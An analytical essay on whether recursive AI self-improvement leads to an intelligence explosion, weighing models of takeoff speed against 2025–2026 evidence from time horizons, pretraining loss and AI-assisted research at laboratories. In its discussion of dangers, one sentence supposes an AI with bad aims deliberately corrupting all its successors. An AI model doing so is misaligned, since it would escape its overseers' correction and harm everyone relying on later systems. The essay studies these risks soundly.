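Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing today's most advanced method of printing chips would take decades, while improving pretraining, the first long stage of training a model, takes months. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also give software the shortest delays and building chip factories the longest. AI could shorten many of these times considerably. For instance, Eth and Davidson considered models that speed up the training of their successors, but they didn't expect such gains to continue forever.

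If each trip round the loop improves AI by the same percentage and the generation time falls to a floor, Ord expects four phases. At first people do the research and growth is exponential at a human pace. Then AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls, and growth accelerates. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster, machine pace. Finally AI approaches some ceiling and levels off. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and could be well below the greatest intelligence physically possible. The acceleration in the second phase fades before the phase ends, so a curve fitted to its early part would overestimate later growth.

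Adding a floor to Solomonoff's series shows how this affects the length of a takeoff. The table gives the time until computers are 16 and 1,024 times as fast as at the start, the first doublings past 10 and 1,000.

| Shortest possible generation | 16 times as fast | 1,024 times as fast | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 45 months | 48 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | 45 months | 51.5 months | 6.5 months |
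| 3 months | 45 months | 63 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 48 months | 84 months | 3 years |
| 1 year | 60 months | 132 months | 6 years |

In the earlier test, a takeoff was soft if this last stretch took one to ten years. Here, any floor from two to twenty months makes the stretch that long.

A minimum generation time counts against "flatline or FOOM". It leads to exponential growth without the exact coincidence that the power-law equation requires, as long as each trip around the loop brings the same percentage gain. Ord finds that constant gain plausible but doesn't derive it. If improvements get harder to find, growth slows. If each trip brings a larger percentage gain than the last, growth is faster than exponential but still doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

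Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the length of the loop limits how fast gains can grow. Burtsev calculates the ratio of how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity to how quickly further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. More staff and computing power speed up this growth, but a gain can never multiply by more than the ratio in each cycle. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a small gain could grow to at most 2.25 times its size in a year.

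None of this refutes Yudkowsky's practical warning, since growth can be too fast for people to respond to without becoming infinite. If each step in the sequence from 2 to 3,263,442 took six months, the full sequence would take two years. Ord's middle category includes growth that fast as well as growth that a government could comfortably keep up with.

Long steps can also make progress less even. In the same sequence, successive steps multiply capability by 3, 7, 43 and 1,807. Each step makes nearly as much progress as two steps at the previous pace, so with one step a year, every release would be a discontinuity of almost two years. That is small compared with the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted, but people used to a system with a capability of 42 would next face one with a capability of 1,806. Ord lists larger jumps between releases among the dangers of recursive self-improvement,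 because society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

He thinks a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape. AI would then advance as much in one year as it used to in ten years of human research. If capability had been doubling once a year, a hundredfold gain would take eight months instead of more than six years. Safety research and public debate might not speed up to match. A laboratory a few months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to years of progress at the old pace, and a single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

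In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he found the possibility credible. He thought this depends largely on whether better AI comes mostly from many small adjustments to existing designs or from rare new ideas. Current models may be able to make the small adjustments, but he thought they had not yet shown they could produce the new ideas.

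### What a finite record can settle

Ord's work also bears on the limited-record claim, because whether growth is singular depends on f(A) all the way up to infinity, and observers only measure part of it. Strong returns can follow weak ones. Without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, observers cannot tell from measurements over a limited range whether an explosion has begun.

Suppose AI improves by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability reaches about 81 million times its starting level after two years, but it remains finite then and at every later date. An observer who assumed a power law would instead expect a singularity.

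Under the equation dA/dt = A log A, A never becomes infinite, but an observer who fits a power law to its growth at any date will predict that it will become infinite exactly one year later. When A is 1,000, its returns match those of a power law with p = 1.14, which reaches infinity in one year. A year later, A is 140,000 times as large, and a new fit again puts infinity one year away.

Measurements can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = √A + A²/1,000,000. While A rises from 1 to 100, the second term is never more than a thousandth of the first, so an observer would measure p = 0.5 and expect percentage growth to keep slowing. But the second term eventually dominates, and if the first hundredfold gain takes three years, capability reaches infinity about forty years after the start. In reality, the second term might represent a feedback loop that is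 too weak to notice at first, such as the one through better chips.

World population is a historical example. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a singular curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. Ord's theorem explains why the curve had to fail at some point, since human generations can't shrink towards zero. But it failed much earlier, because within about a decade people were having fewer children and population growth began to slow, a change that was not in the data.

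Even with the right equation, an observer may recognize acceleration late. Li and colleagues model progress as separate ideas that arrive at random times, either at a steady rate or at one that rises with each idea. The observer knows the starting rate and how much each idea would raise it, and must decide which process is under way with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case. Software initially doubles about every four and a half months. If the process is accelerating, the average times are as follows.

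| Effect of each idea | Ideas needed | Time until the observer can tell | Time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer can tell early whether growth is accelerating if progress comes from many small ideas, but almost too late to use the answer if it comes from a few large ones. An observer who doesn't know how strong the acceleration would be is worse off, because a weak enough acceleration looks just like steady growth and no fixed number of ideas guarantees a reliable answer. These figures come from a model in which growth is singular, with no delay. They are not forecasts, but they show how hard the problem is even for an observer with unusually good information.

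Ord's limit applies to both optimists and pessimists. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam says he could be wrong and asks for better data. In November, Dean Ball's essay *Iron Makes Iron* described the alarm after the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A feedback loop that is weak today may get stronger, and a doubled pace may be a one-time gain.

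A measurement at one company can also miss feedback that passes through other companies. Suppose Burtsev's ratio is 0.6 for each of two laboratories on its own, so gains at either would die out. If each also passes on gains worth 0.5 to the other, the ratio for the pair is 1.1, and gains grow. Burtsev adds that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of such growth. A large budget can produce fast progress without it, and a loop with a ratio barely above 1 may amplify gains too slowly for anyone to notice.

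Ord would still count a local growth exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which should be easier to measure than capability because a company knows when it started training a model and when that model began to help with research.

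His result is also about infinity, whereas governments and laboratories mostly need to know about the next few years. A measurement that is wrong about infinity can still be useful for those years. The observer who fits a power law to A log A at A = 1,000 wrongly expects infinity within a year, but also predicts that the next tenfold gain will take about 15 weeks, which is right to within two days. The limited-record claim is therefore a much stronger warning about where a curve will end than about its next stretch, unless the causes of progress change within that stretch, for example because AI takes over the last research tasks that still had to wait for people.

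## What the record of AI progress up to 2026 can show

AI now does part of the work of improving AI. This has begun to change the causes of progress in the way Yudkowsky thought would make old trends unreliable, so the limited-record claim can now be tested on AI itself. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what such a test would have to look like.

### Smooth in hindsight

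Yudkowsky did not deny that progress looks smooth on some graph. He said that after any takeoff, however fast, people could look back and find precursors to the final system. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was almost critical. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. In each case some quantity rose gradually, but an observer at the time would have had to know which one to plot.

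Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Once somebody finds the right measure, the graph shows that the AI's IQ grew at the same rate throughout. At that rate, the year in which society changes begins less than two and a half years after the minor paper.

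Defenders of Christiano's view can also explain away a jump by redefining the field afterwards. He expects jumps to be rare where many people work, because they make the easy improvements early. A critic objected that if an obscure technique brought a sudden leap, a defender could always say that hardly anyone had been working on it. Christiano answered that a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important fields people notice it and invest in it before it catches up. Observers can then track the continuous progress of both techniques and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

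He therefore wanted both of them to make predictions in advance. He claimed that AI performance would grow predictably as well as continuously. Choosing the axis afterwards can make nearly any history look continuous, but it doesn't change whether a forecast was correct.

### The Olympiad forecasts

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

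The result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's forecasts of this kind about twice as much as Christiano's. If no AI had won, and taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16 percent, the result would have favoured Christiano by at most 92 to 84, which is very weak evidence. Both men also thought gold unlikely, so both misjudged the pace of progress from the record up to 2021.

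The contest result tells us less about takeoff. No forecast about school mathematics contests follows from the keyhole argument, and the AIs that won had not designed themselves. Christiano's general view is that a slightly worse version should come first, and two systems had come within a point of gold the year before. The result is therefore evidence against his claim that progress would be predictable, but it hardly counts against continuity.

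### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length, measured in the time a skilled person needs, at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

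GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who were timed were skilled but new to the task, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work.

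The longest time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizons of public models had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks.

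Extrapolating the seven-month trend from March 2025 would have given about seven hours by November 2026, which was too low by a factor of nearly four, or about thirteen months behind. This gives some support to the limited-record claim, since a six-year trend failed within two years. But someone who planned around the trend would have been about a year late, a much smaller error than missing an explosion.

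Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, did better by allowing for a change of pace. Her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between 15 and 40. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out early in the year with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original median.

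The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November probably doesn't show a slowdown, even though it works out to a doubling only about every eight months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the first had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who failed the tasks. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, though an error that grows with task length would. For instance, METR may have hired stronger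 people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

### One break or a steady acceleration?

A feedback loop that was getting stronger should keep shortening the doubling time, while a single change of method should shorten it only once. The time horizons look more like the result of a single change. *METR Time Horizons* calculated from METR's January 2026 update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure in November. This is not conclusive, because an estimate based mostly on older models will be slow to reflect a recent change.

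The usual explanation for the faster pace is reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning (practice at tasks, with rewards for success) to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The dates don't quite match, because *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the most likely break in the time horizons at about April 2024, and OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model until that September.

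*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on compute. This had not happened by November 2026, and the prediction could still fail.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a later and much sharper change. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent.

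In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported models' losses on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other reasonable fits give a speedup of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

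Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would take less than five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new rate, and nearly three years at the old one.

The break may reflect when OpenAI's research reached its models more than how fast the research was going. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining, applied its backlog of ideas and then quickly scaled up on computers it already had.

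From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or a little under 0.06 a year. If gw is right, that average is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of the two slopes, and progress should slow when the backlog runs out. OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

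Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but gives two reasons for caution. The sample of code is small, and the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came two years before the break, so it could have distorted the earlier slope but would not by itself produce the steep fall in 2026.

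### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data. METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause.

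80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research. A hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think either could explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing.

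If the estimate is right, without AI's help Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that speed by 1.6. In the reactor comparison, this makes k about 0.4. METR's wider range for the whole speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times, gives a k between about 0.2 and 0.5. A loop of that strength amplifies what people do but can't sustain itself. k will presumably rise as AI takes on more of the work.

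nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation for the same data. On the ordinary Epoch index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as it used to. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first acceleration, since they were not good enough at the time. The second might be the same gain arriving later at another company.

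If Anthropic only caught up with a training method, its progress should continue at the new rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising, and OpenAI's should rise a second time. A single doubling at each company fits both explanations. I would still give METR's judgment more weight than an argument from the shape of two curves, because METR saw how Anthropic's staff work, but readers can't see its main evidence.

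### The choice of measure

Whether progress counts as linear or exponential often depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs' ratings have risen linearly for decades, by about 45 points a year. Every 400 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so those odds have grown exponentially, by about 30 percent a year.

Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent working on a long task behaves as if it had a constant risk of failing in each minute. On that model, halving the risk doubles the agent's time horizon. If the risk fell by the same amount each year until it reached zero, the time horizon would go to infinity on a definite date, even though the agent had only stopped making fatal mistakes on this type of task.

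*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal steps like a thermometer's, so scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

A sudden break is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gentle curve is. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a curve into a straight line, but it multiplies the slopes just before and just after a break by the same factor. If two measures track the same ability, a sevenfold change in slope in one must therefore appear as a sevenfold change in the other. Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in early 2026, while METR's researchers found no break at that time in either the Epoch index or METR's own. So, unless noise is hiding the break, loss and the indexes are not measuring the same thing.

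In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
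| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Someone who tracked only loss would have seen no change between GPT-4o and o3, although the score rose by 22 points. They would also have judged GPT-4.5 the most advanced of the four models, even though it scored lower than both reasoning models. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer. Getting better at this raises benchmark scores without helping a model predict the next token.

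The disagreement over "emergent" abilities is also about measurement. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared quite suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. Steady progress on the steps then looks like a leap in the final score. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves 11 percent of such problems, one at 95 percent solves 60 percent, and one at 99 percent solves 90 percent.

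Schaeffer's argument favours smooth measures such as loss, but OpenAI's loss figures did little to indicate which abilities would appear. Pachocki still calls the new abilities in mathematics and computer security emergent, because it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those levels of loss. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented on the graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on the scale. The evidence here supports Yudkowsky's hindsight objection. Pachocki also makes a forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what the abilities will be.

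Researchers could give partial credit, so that a rise from 80 to 95 percent on single steps is visible before models start to solve whole problems. They could also publish, before training a model, which abilities they expect at which loss or score. Even repeated forecasting failures would show how much warning a smooth curve gives.

Counts of real achievements avoid some of the problem, since they don't depend on how a test is scored. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries around January 2026. It found that the discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat, while the discovery of better optimizations had not accelerated dramatically. A single number for AI progress would have hidden these differences. Optimization showed the least change, and it is probably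 the most relevant of the three to takeoff because it is the closest to AI research.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test can't measure further progress once models pass nearly all of it. Pachocki notes that models had largely exhausted the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4. In May 2026, METR warned on its graph that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

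The test has few tasks longer than 16 hours, so it can barely distinguish a model with a 50-hour horizon from one with a 500-hour horizon. A takeoff could therefore begin above the range the test measures, which is where observers most need measurements according to the limited-record claim. Replacing the test makes that range measurable again but breaks the continuity of the record, as the comparison between Opus 4.6 and the 27-hour models showed.

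Longer tasks are expensive because they require paying skilled people for days or weeks of work. METR has tried a measure without a top score, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further one percent cost about $2,500 of human work.

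Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on the record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, and the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models might do much better. But this is close to a direct measurement of AI doing AI research, and the test has no maximum score for models to reach.

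Automatic scoring also limits the record, because it favours tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI at work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle in that work at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's graph would predict. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Data from work inside the laboratories is better evidence about the research loop than a benchmark is, though five months is a short period for judging a trend.

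Self-reports have the opposite bias. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's rate of progress had not quite doubled. People may overrate their tools, or AI may speed up tasks that were not holding the research back. Either way, the company's overall rate of progress is the figure that matters for takeoff.

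Revenue has no top score either, and in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd prefers it because it is hard to game. Revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for. But revenue lags behind ability and depends on how fast customers adopt a product, so it would be a late signal of a fast takeoff.

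Loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows how low that floor is. If it were 0.3 for OpenAI's sample, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have covered a third of the distance. If it were 0.6, the same fall would have covered well over half. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, and each small reduction in loss to bring a larger increase in intelligence. Someone watching the loss curve could then mistake an acceleration in ability for a slowdown.

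### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Companies use their best models before anybody else can. METR's assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models that were better than any public one and whose training ended between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks that, given these internal models, it is no longer plausible that Anthropic made a single step up with its model Mythos and otherwise progressed at the old rate. He writes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

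dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph in several ways and found a compromise. A jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. The choice between a pure step and a lasting acceleration therefore depends on a few points that the public could not see until METR published them.

If a company always releases its models four months late, the public record shows the correct rate of progress, four months behind. A changing delay distorts the rate. If the delay grows from zero to four months over a year, outsiders see eight months of progress in twelve and conclude that AI has slowed by a third. When the company then releases everything it has, they see four months of progress in a day. Christiano allowed for this in 2021, when he said that technologies now seem to burst onto the scene mainly because large private projects keep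 quiet until they have results, though he thought this was becoming rarer.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double slightly more than once in that period. Other internal models have had shorter leads over public ones. Two of the internal results in METR's graph were less than two points ahead of public models with the same dates, a gap that dprkay converts to about three weeks of progress.

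Outsiders can't work out the delays for themselves. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, but as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the run begin. METR's graph of time horizons covers public models, and METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. METR's count of discoveries may also miss some that laboratories are keeping secret.

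Companies could remedy this most directly by reporting test scores for every large model when its training ends, along with the dates when training finished and staff began using it. Outsiders could then separate the pace of research from the timing of releases. Common test data would make the scores comparable. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft has already measured one of its own models on OpenAI's sample of code. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are comparable because both companies split text into tokens in the same way.
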